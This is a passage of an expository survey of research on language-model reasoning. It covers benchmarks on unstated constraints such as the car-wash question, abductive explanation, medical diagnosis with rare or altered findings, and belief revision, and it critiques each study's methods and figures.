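The car wash could be an isolated blind spot. To see how far the problem extends, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday prompts. Its 142 base scenarios each combine a salient cue with an unstated constraint. The cue is that something is close, quick or cheap, or that its name seems to fit the task. They ran each prompt ten times on 14 models and had another language model grade the answers. The constraints belong to five families:

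| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed at that hour | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

The models averaged 84.2% across these scenarios, from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. They respected most constraints, so their failures don't show a general inability to use unstated facts. Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models, with GPT-5.4 scoring 60.6% on it and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%.

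Models were also less accurate when the cue was stronger, which is consistent with the distance sweeps. Li and colleagues wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the cue for 19 scenarios, for example by moving the car wash from 50 metres away to two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue.

Presence may be harder because questions tend to include a detail that points to the other constraints, such as a flat tyre or a late hour. The car-wash question contains no hint that walking would cause a problem. *PhysDox* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In that benchmark, models look for physically impossible steps in plans for measuring the body's signals. Before testing any model, the researchers ranked the constraints by how much unstated physical reasoning each required. Human experts outscored the models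 by 49.6 percentage points on the six most implicit constraints and by 24.2 on the six most explicit.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a related weakness in technical work. The researchers changed one condition in standard problems so that the standard method no longer applied. They calculated in advance the answer that method would give, so they could tell whether a model had wrongly used it or failed for another reason. Com²'s scores don't separate these two kinds of failure. The models made systematic and similar mistakes, such as continuing to use an approximation outside the range where it holds.

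*BrainBench* covers more kinds of trap with far fewer questions, 100 split equally among 20 categories. In one question, someone whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the solution or call the provider. Of the eight Anthropic and OpenAI models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models averaged 40.0% on the category closest to HOB's presence family, which tied for the lowest average, and 95.0% on exponential growth, a classic trap that textbooks often explain.

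The low presence score agrees with HOB's, but it comes from only five questions. The paper also describes ten runs per question, but its totals, such as 241 correct out of 300, fit three runs. Every model failed the same three of the 100 questions on every run. Those questions may expose a shared blind spot, or their listed answers may be wrong. A human baseline could help settle this, but the benchmark has none. It describes its questions as trivially easy for humans, but people's 71.5% on the car wash question is a reason to check.

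### How caution can pass for insight

A model may correctly answer "drive" to the car-wash question because it has inferred that the car must be there, or because it always recommends driving. To tell these apart, one has to ask a question in which the car doesn't need to be there. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk.

HOB includes 141 rewrites of this kind. The models averaged 73.9% accuracy on them, and 11 of the 14 did worse than on the originals. This suggests that some of their correct answers to the originals came from a tendency to answer cautiously. But the rewrites differed in length from the originals by about ten words on average, so other changes in wording could have caused the drop.

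For a cleaner comparison, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs in which one small edit reverses the correct answer. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one that anybody can carry on foot. Claude helped draft the texts. Five raters, from a pool of 22 trained annotators, then judged each version. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action and two auditors confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. Li and colleagues stopped once 100 of their 141 candidates had qualified.

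In July 2026, ten models each answered both versions of every scenario seven times. The models chose between two labelled options, so a simple program could read the answers.

Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the rate at which a model chooses the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> the rate at which it chooses that same action after the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

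*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

Selectivity is 1 for a model that always switches correctly and 0 for a model that always, or never, recommends the cautious option.

Selectivity converts easily into an accuracy. The model is right at a rate of *p*<sub>A</sub> on one half of the questions and 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub> on the other half, so its balanced accuracy is:

(*p*<sub>A</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>) / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2

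Ordinary accuracy, which counts only questions where the constraint applies, is just *p*<sub>A</sub>. It exceeds balanced accuracy by:

*p*<sub>A</sub> − (1 + *S*) / 2 = (*p*<sub>R</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)) / 2

This is half the difference between two error rates, the rate of applying an absent constraint and the rate of missing a real one. Ordinary accuracy therefore flatters any model that errs on the side of caution, and all ten models did:

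| | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 82.6% |
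| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 93.3% |

GPT-5.4 has an ordinary accuracy of 92%, but it also chose the constraint-respecting action 31% of the time when there was no constraint. Its selectivity is therefore 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is 1.61/2, or about 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest ordinary accuracy of the ten, at 100%, but ranks fourth on balanced accuracy, with 91%, because its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The human raters have lower ordinary accuracy than Claude Opus 4.6 but higher balanced accuracy, because their selectivity is 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86 (0.87 before rounding).

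The human figure of 0.87 is optimistic because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios, and a new group of people would probably score lower. A scenario was included only if at least four of the five raters agreed on each version, so *p*<sub>A</sub> was at least 0.8 for the raters and *p*<sub>R</sub> was at most 0.2. This guaranteed them a selectivity of at least 0.6, which is about what GPT-5.4 achieved without such a guarantee. Even without correcting for this, it isn't clear that the top four models are less selective than people, because their 95% confidence intervals all include 0.87. The models in the lower half of the table are clearly less selective.

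The two kinds of error have different implications for breadth. A model that misses a real constraint either didn't consider the unusual case or gave it too little weight. If it applies a constraint that isn't there, it has abandoned the usual answer without good reason, and a test made up entirely of trick questions would reward it for doing so.

By July 2026, the strongest models seldom missed a constraint. Even on the 16 presence scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the action that respected the constraint every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models haven't solved the car-wash problem, which is true of some of them, but the best models' remaining errors are mostly excess caution. The fame of the original question may have helped some models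 with the presence scenarios.

Much of the weaker models' difficulty on CORE-100 seems to lie in recalling the constraint unprompted, since they could use it when it was stated. Li and colleagues added a clause to each question that either stated the constraint (the couch is too heavy to carry) or gave an irrelevant detail of similar length (the couch has a grey cover). Compared with the irrelevant detail, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and by 12 for GPT-OSS-120B.

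### Plans that can't work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) reported much lower scores on SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 questions. Each question asks for help with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. To pass, a model has to point out that the plan is impossible and not supply one that ignores the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%.

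Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to salience bias, a tendency to focus on a question's prominent details and overlook what the task requires. In line with this, models passed less often when a question contained more distracting numbers.

The scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They tested each candidate question on a strong reasoning model, rewrote those it solved too easily, and kept those that made it fail. This explains how the top score on SaliTrap can be 54.8% when Kimi K2.5 scored 93.5% on HOB. SaliTrap also lacks matching questions in which the plan would work, so a model that objected to every plan could score very well.

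Models often noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its responses and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.5%. Wu and colleagues calculate that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after noticing the problem, but their formula leaves out the cases in which it noticed and rightly refused. With those cases included, the rate is about 60% for GLM-5.1 and a little under 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

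Wu and colleagues retested four models on the cases in which the model had noticed the trap but complied anyway, this time asking about the underlying fact without the distracting task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. This is good evidence that models can state a fact correctly when asked and still fail to act on it. It is weaker evidence about the cases in which the models never mentioned the problem, because Wu and colleagues didn't retest those.

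Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were both released in April 2026. No published results for the car-wash question, BrainBench, HOB, CORE-100 or SaliTrap appear to cover a model released since July, so it is unknown how often current models make these errors.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

If a model has the fact but doesn't use it, the right instructions might get it to. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 tries per prompt. Without extra instructions, the model never recommended driving. Facts about the user, including that their car was parked in the driveway, raised its success rate to 30%. The rate was 85% with STAR, a structure from job-interview coaching that asks for the situation, task, action and result in that order. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it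 focused on getting the person there. Stating the goal seems to have helped more than having facts about the user.

The improvement was fragile. In the follow-up *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short STAR prompt, and it answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When Jo put the same STAR instructions inside the 60-line prompt of a working interview-coaching app, the success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, over 20 tries each.

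Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model recommended walking and only afterwards worked out that the car had to be there. This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also differed in length, role and subject matter, and Jo didn't test whether the success rate recovered without those instructions. The follow-up also has no run of Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so some of the 100% may be due to the newer model.

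Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check feasibility first made it pass more SaliTrap questions, but they didn't test whether it also began to reject sensible plans. Jo's experiments have the same limitation, and a STAR prompt might make a model tell the person who only wants a gift card to drive.

Li and colleagues checked for this by running three prompts on both halves of CORE-100 with four models, which gave 12 comparisons. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Even if no prompt had any effect, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 46% of the time, so they applied a stricter threshold. Only the prompt to break down the goal passed it, and only with DeepSeek R1, whose selectivity rose by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimates were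 negative.

A lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain these small effects. GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence constraints, yet each of the three prompts raised its ordinary accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Listing conditions also made it apply constraints that were absent 4.9 points more often.

A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 but hardly changed its ordinary accuracy, so a test without the second half of each pair would have missed the drop.

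On HOB, however, listing conditions helped: GPT-5.4 answered 74.8% of prompts correctly in all ten runs, up from 65.8%. Its accuracy improved both where a constraint applied and where none did, so extra caution can't explain the gain. HOB and CORE-100 differ in their scenarios, answer format and grading, and Li and colleagues couldn't determine which of these caused the results to differ.

The grading instructions alone can distort results of this kind. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade CORE-100 answers whose correctness they already knew. When they told it about the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong. With neutral instructions, it graded all 480 answers in the sample correctly.

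This calls for caution about a more alarming result. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* reports that similar prompts made ten models apply constraints that were absent over 40 percentage points more often on average. That study used an earlier set of scenarios, and a language model graded every answer. The CORE-100 figures are more trustworthy because a program read the chosen option directly. They show that the prompts, apart from the fourth, had little effect in either direction.

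## Can models explain unlikely outcomes and consider rare causes?

The answer to the car-wash question depends on one unstated fact, which few people dispute once somebody points it out. But a surprising event can have many explanations. Someone who comes home to an open front door might suspect a burglar, a forgetful flatmate or a faulty latch, and has to think of these possibilities before choosing between them.

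This is abductive reasoning, which means finding an explanation that would make an observation likely if it were true. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) set out its logical form. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian et al., 2026) divides it into two stages, generating candidate explanations and selecting the best one.

### Why would Cameron stay for more sushi?

*UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of 20,947 short contexts, each paired with an unlikely outcome. In one, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and really dislikes it, but the outcome is that Cameron will want to stay and eat more. The task is to explain how the context could lead to the outcome. One answer is that Cameron doesn't want to disappoint a partner who was excited about sharing the meal.

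A good explanation has to be believable in itself as well as make the outcome likely. Suppose Cameron has an excited partner at 10% of such meals and then stays 40% of the time. That route to the outcome has a probability of 4%. Now suppose that in one meal in 1,000 Cameron has lost a bet and must eat ten more pieces, and then stays 95% of the time. That route has a probability of about 0.1%. The bet makes the outcome more likely than the partner does, but the partner is about 42 times as probable as the real reason. (These figures are invented.)

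UNcommonsense is easier than Com² in one respect. It gives the model the unlikely outcome at the start, so the model doesn't have to notice a blocking event or resist the usual ending. A good score therefore shows that a model can explain how an unlikely outcome came about when asked, but doesn't show whether it would consider that outcome unprompted.

The outcomes are also less strange than the name suggests. Zhao and colleagues took most of them from wrong answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about social situations and one about four-sentence stories, and had GPT-4 write the rest. The researchers then had GPT-4 rate how likely each outcome was on a scale from 1 to 5, and discarded those rated 4 or 5. About half of the human-written outcomes in the social set still had a rating of 3. Only 7–15% of outcomes, depending on their source, were rated 1.

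### Human ideas and GPT-4's prose

The explanations came from three sources. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote about 41,700 of them. GPT-4 wrote its own, and it also refined the crowdworkers' explanations by adding detail. As a control, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 refine some of its own explanations too. Crowdworkers then compared each kind with GPT-4's unrefined explanation, on 500 examples from each set:

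| Explanation compared with GPT-4's own | Social situations: wins / losses | Short stories: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker's | 30.8% / 32.4% | 19.2% / 42.6% |
| Crowdworker's, refined by GPT-4 | 43.2% / 20.0% | 28.4% / 23.0% |
| GPT-4's, refined by GPT-4 | 33.8% / 21.2% | 26.4% / 28.2% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. (For the crowdworkers' unrefined stories, the published percentages, ties included, add up to 111, so at least one of them is wrong.)

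On social situations, human ideas refined by GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Some of that advantage came from the extra round of writing, since GPT-4 also improved on its own first attempts. But its wins exceeded its losses by 23 points when it refined a human idea and by only 13 when it refined its own. On the stories, the lead of 28.4% to 23.0% is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if raters had no real preference.

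In one story, a band starts to play, the power goes out and nobody can see, yet people end up dancing in a well-lit room. GPT-4 explained that someone in the audience lit the room with a powerful flashlight while the band played acoustically, which is detailed but hard to believe. A crowdworker wrote only that "they found the light switch", which leaves a lot out. GPT-4 rewrote this so that a manager finds the circuit breaker and restores the power. The crowdworker's idea that the lights came back on was better than its wording, and GPT-4 added a believable way for it to happen.

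Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's explanations were more specific than the crowdworkers' but less diverse. The evidence for the difference in diversity is fairly thin. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the average distance between explanations, which was 1.29 for the crowdworkers and 1.26 for GPT-4. The comparison is also between 156 people and a single model, and any one of those people might have produced a narrower range than GPT-4 did.

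Raters may also have preferred the human ideas partly because GPT-4 wrote more about them. The human explanations averaged about 78 tokens after GPT-4 refined them, compared with 26 for GPT-4's own explanations in the social set and 38 in the stories. Those didn't get longer when GPT-4 refined them.

Crowdworkers also got fuller instructions than GPT-4. They had a page of rules and examples requiring explanations to be relevant, consistent, plausible and persuasive, while GPT-4 had three sample explanations and no rules. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the crowdworkers' instructions, the refined human explanations still won on social situations, by 44% to 21%, but their lead on the stories disappeared, at 35% to 34%. So the evidence that GPT-4 was better at writing up possibilities than at generating them comes mainly from the social situations.

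### Newer models, and who judges them

By 2026, a model could apparently write better explanations than those written by crowdworkers and refined by GPT-4. Salimi and colleagues ran 11 models on 200 UNcommonsense examples and had a language model compare their explanations with the crowdworkers' originals and the refined versions. GPT-4o won 56.0% of comparisons with the originals but only 33.0% with the refined versions, while GPT-5.4 won 84.0% and 61.5%. The best open model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, won 41.0% against the refined versions.

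The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is large, and the judge was instructed not to reward length or polish. But the 2023 preferences came from people, and a model's preferences can differ greatly from theirs.

*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to 1,015 pairs of images and outcomes. In 515 of them, the picture looks odd and the outcome is ordinary, such as a blackened banana and someone enjoying banana bread. In the other 500, an ordinary picture comes with a surprising outcome, such as a backpack on a bench and an arrest. One explanation is that someone hid drugs in the bag while its owner was in the toilet. As in the text version, human explanations were rated less specific than a model's, averaging 2.3 out of 5 against 3.5.

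Son and colleagues compared explanations from seven fairly small open models with human explanations refined by GPT-4o, which also served as the judge. Without examples to imitate, the models' explanations won between 23% and 42% of the time. With five randomly chosen examples, explanations from Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal won 63% of the time on the odd pictures, but when people judged 50 of these cases, they preferred them only 12% of the time. On the ordinary pictures, its explanations won 65% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 44% when people did.

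Salimi and colleagues used a different judging prompt and tested text alone, so their results may hold up better. Still, a human comparison would be much stronger evidence that GPT-5.4's explanations are now better than the refined ones. Both the model's judgements and the human ones compare one explanation with another, so they don't measure how many distinct possibilities a model can think of.

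A different experiment by Salimi and colleagues comes closer to measuring that. It used DDXPlus, a collection of patient cases covering 49 diseases. GPT-5.4 put the right diagnosis in its top three in 98.7% of 400 cases when it had a list of candidates to rank, but in only 63.0% of 200 cases when it had to name three diagnoses without a list. The model seems to have been much worse at coming up with the right disease than at recognising it.

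The size of this gap is less certain than its existence. A list makes any guess more likely to succeed, and a small Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 70.0% with the list and 32.0% without it. The marking was also strict, counting a broader or narrower name for the right disease as wrong. Models can also struggle to choose from a list. On murder mysteries with the suspects listed, GPT-5.4 picked the culprit 60.8% of the time and GPT-4o 68.0%, while people averaged 92.1%.

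### When should a doctor suspect something rare?

Diagnosis is a form of abductive reasoning, and it is usually right to suspect common diseases first. Zhao and colleagues mention someone who tries a massage chair and develops small, itchy, red welts. The cause could be vibratory urticaria, a rare allergic-type reaction to vibration, but a common cause, such as irritation from the fabric, is far more likely.

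Suppose irritation is initially 1,000 times as likely as vibratory urticaria (all figures in this example are invented). Itching doesn't help distinguish them, because both cause it. But suppose the patient mentions that the same welts appeared on their hands after they used a lawnmower. If 80% of people with vibratory urticaria would report something like this, and only 0.4% of people with irritation would, the report multiplies the odds of vibratory urticaria by 200. The odds are then 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%.

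Irritation is still the better guess, but a cheap, safe test now makes sense. The doctor holds a vibrating device against the patient's forearm and a welt appears. If the test causes a welt in 90% of patients with vibratory urticaria and 1% of those without it, the odds of vibratory urticaria rise to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%, so it would be a mistake to keep blaming the fabric.

A doctor should abandon the common diagnosis when the findings favour the rare one strongly enough to outweigh its lower initial probability. A single finding can be enough if the common disease can't produce it. Several weaker findings can also be enough together, provided they aren't different signs of the same thing. A doctor may need to test for a rare disease long before it becomes the most likely explanation, particularly if it is dangerous and treatable. A model that always named the most likely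 disease could be accurate on average and still fail to suggest a test for a dangerous, treatable one.

### Exam questions with unfamiliar answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could answer medical exam questions when the expected answer was missing. They took 100 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions in March and April 2025:

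| Model | Original | With the correct answer removed | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned through the questions would do equally well on both versions, since the patient is the same. But the altered version demands more knowledge, because choosing "none of the other answers" requires confidence that every listed option is wrong, including the second-best ones, while the original only requires finding the best option on the list. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, but the study didn't test any.

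This test also doesn't involve unusual patients. In the printed example, Bedi and colleagues removed the correct answer, "Reassurance", which is ordinary medical advice. The results show that models often accepted a worse option when the correct one was missing, which is a different failure from overlooking a rare disease.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) tested both models and doctors on unusual patients. Its 100 questions, called mARC-QA, were written to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method stops someone from seeing a better one. One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, a common cause of bleeding in the brain, but who was born without a brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. In response to another, OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the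 forehead with a cuff that doesn't exist.

Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. The physicians' score suggests that the questions were hard for people too. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, they averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%, so the model's mistakes followed a different pattern from theirs.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. Unlike a set of minimal pairs, mARC-QA also doesn't penalise excess caution, and 53 of its 100 questions included an option to seek more information.

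### Following the finding that changes the diagnosis

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases from DDXPlus. Each pair has an original case and a version in which they replaced the findings that distinguish the original disease from its closest competitor, making the competitor the right diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% of them sound.

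The main measure is the trap rate. Among the pairs where a model diagnosed the original case correctly, it is the share in which the model gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. Dividing the published rate of getting both cases right by the rate of getting the original right also shows how often a model followed the new evidence:

| Model | Original case right | If so, altered case right | If so, old diagnosis repeated | If so, some other error |
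|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29.1% | 51.9% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20.5% | 60.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29.4% | 43.0% | 27.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do far better on ordinary exams, scoring 96.3% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical examination, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. Part of the difference comes from how Chen, Zhu and colleagues chose their cases. They kept only those in which the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor were within half a percentage point of each other. Even the original cases were therefore close calls, so a model that couldn't tell the two diseases apart would sometimes get the original right by luck and then look as if it had fallen into the trap.

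Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that stronger models fall into the trap more often because they have stronger priors. The table gives a reason to doubt this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower trap rate than GPT-5 but was no better at finding the new diagnosis. It made more errors of other kinds instead.

All three models still did poorly, sometimes because they failed to use a finding at all. GPT-5 completely ignored the key symptoms in more than 35% of its errors. In many others, it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away.

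Models may also find it harder to produce the new diagnosis than to recognize it. The researchers showed each altered case and its new diagnosis to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and included the pair only if at least two of the three agreed that the diagnosis was correct. These models often accepted a diagnosis that they had failed to produce. However, they may have been lenient judges and might have accepted the old diagnosis too. Doctors didn't take the test, so it's unclear how well a person would do. The test also covers common diseases, so it doesn't show how models handle rare ones.

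### Rare diseases

Rare diseases affect about 400 million people, and patients wait an average of 6.2 years for a confirmed diagnosis. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and presents RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones.

RaDaR was tested on 12,938 cases of 3,727 rare diseases. Given only the vague signs available early in an illness, it included the right disease among its five suggestions 42.5% of the time, compared with 38.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1. With decisive evidence, such as a telling test result, this rose to 70.3%. Vague signs may not justify putting a rare disease in the top five, so the low early scores don't necessarily reflect reasoning errors. Such errors are a more likely explanation for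 the roughly 30% of cases that RaDaR missed even with decisive evidence.

The training helped most with the rarest diseases. When tested on early signs, RaDaR led the next-best model by about 1 point for diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000 and by 7 points for those that affect 1 in a million.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues also had RaDaR suggest up to ten diseases at each visit in the records of 113 patients. It listed the final diagnosis before doctors first recorded suspecting it in 61% of cases, at the same visit in 26%, and not by that visit in 13%. On average it was 1.9 months ahead. But doctors may have considered some of these diseases earlier without writing them down, and they would also have had to investigate the model's other suggestions.

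A randomised trial provides better evidence that such suggestions help. It included 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and the 76 who completed it diagnosed five cases each. Those who could use both RaDaR and the internet were 21 percentage points more accurate on rare diseases than those who could use only the internet.

Pooling several models can also widen the search. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system that combines the suggestions of different models, and compares it with 11 models, including GPT-5, on 8,567 cases. Together, the models produced an average of 26.7 distinct diagnoses per case. The combined system put the right disease in its top five 79.6% of the time at the first visit, and 96.1% of the time once test results were in. It also ranked the right disease first in 15.3% of the first-visit cases that at least ten of the models had got wrong. The models varied, as the 156 crowdworkers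 did, and a varied group can cover possibilities that each of its members would miss.

None of these rare-disease results measures false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 patients at a clinic has a certain rare disease, and a model flags 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't (again, invented figures). Only about one flag in 57 would be correct. A trial that mixed rare diseases with common illnesses that resemble them would show whether doctors using such a model also send more patients for unnecessary tests.

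## Do models adjust when something sudden happens?

In most of the medical tests, models had all of a patient's findings before they answered. Com²'s Intervention task likewise includes the sudden event in the question. In a conversation or a long task, a model may also get new information after it has reached a conclusion, and then have to revise that conclusion or undo actions based on it.

Defeasible reasoning means drawing a conclusion that later evidence may overturn. Suppose an assistant has to get Dana to a 9:15 train from a station 20 minutes away. Trains usually run, so the assistant books a cab for 8:40. At 8:20 it receives a message that the 9:15 is cancelled and the next train leaves at 10:15. The first booking was sensible on the evidence at the time, but the assistant should now move the cab to 9:40. If the message had been about the station café closing, the assistant should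 have kept the 8:40 booking.

The assistant could go wrong in four ways:

- It overlooks the message about the train.
- It mentions the cancellation but leaves the cab at 8:40.
- It changes the booking because the café is closed.
- It decides to move the cab at 8:45, when the driver is already waiting.

Overlooking the message or failing to consider its consequences would fit Com²'s idea of limited breadth, but an assistant that decides too late may only be slow. A test that checks only the final booking can't show which of these failures occurred.

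### Changing a conclusion in text

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested about 30 models on Belief-R, which adapts a task psychologists had used on people. In one example, the first two statements are that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It follows that she will study late. The third statement is that she will study late if the library stays open. The expected answer changes to "may or may not", because a closed library would stop her. In a matching question, the third statement is instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, and the expected answer is still that she will study late.

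Asked directly, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 16.8% of the questions where the conclusion should change and 86.7% of those where it should stay the same. Its average of 51.7% was the highest among the eight large models, but a program that never changed its conclusion would average 50%. Models that changed their conclusions more often when they should also did so more often when they shouldn't. For example, Mixtral, prompted to plan first, scored 44.0% on the first kind of question and 53.1% on the second.

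Keeping the conclusion isn't clearly a mistake, though. The question is what "necessarily had to follow" if all the statements are true, and in strict logic the first two still guarantee that she studies late. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with people on "if" statements in four languages. Some models followed the logical rules perfectly but missed the extra inferences that people draw. A model like that would fail Belief-R's update questions even if it had overlooked nothing.

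Belief-R can therefore distinguish models that revise too little from models that revise too much, but it can't show why a model kept its conclusion. It also has no independent human score, because Wilie and colleagues used annotators' answers as the correct ones and kept only questions on which at least four of five annotators agreed.

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) reduced the ambiguity by using made-up words and computing every answer from fixed rules. To give an invented example, a model might read that kitylus normally glow, then that a particular kitylu is an exception. They put nine models through 900 conversations that revealed one fact at a time. After each fact, they asked whether the conclusion held. In the conversations about general rules and exceptions, they then asked whether the fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

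The second question helps distinguish failing to notice a fact from failing to act on it. When a fact counted against a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model labelled the fact as weakening 95.4% of the time but gave the right verdict on the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. GPT-5.1, run without extended reasoning, gave the right verdict about 97% of the time after supporting facts and 3.5% after weakening ones.

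These models seem to have recognised that the fact weakened the conclusion and accepted the conclusion anyway. The two answers don't flatly contradict each other, because in ordinary English one can accept a conclusion while admitting that something has weakened it. Some of the apparent recognition also depended on the models having just been asked about the conclusion. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the fact's effect first, Gemma-4-31B's rate of recognising weakening facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%.

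*DERELAB* also includes irrelevant facts that shouldn't change a model's answer. In conversations about branching categories, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after more than a third of these facts, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so less than 1% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test people, so it's unknown how many of these errors a person would make.

Models can also be too quick to give up a conclusion. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if no candidate had it, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score. The researchers then withdraw B's priority, but B is still the right choice because B has the highest score.

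All ten models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% accuracy when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. A model that ignored the withdrawal would have kept B and been right, so overlooking it can't explain the low score. The models seem to have assumed that losing one reason for B meant B was no longer the answer. Some written answers excluded the candidate altogether, perhaps because the models took "withdraw" to apply to the candidate and not just to the candidate's priority.

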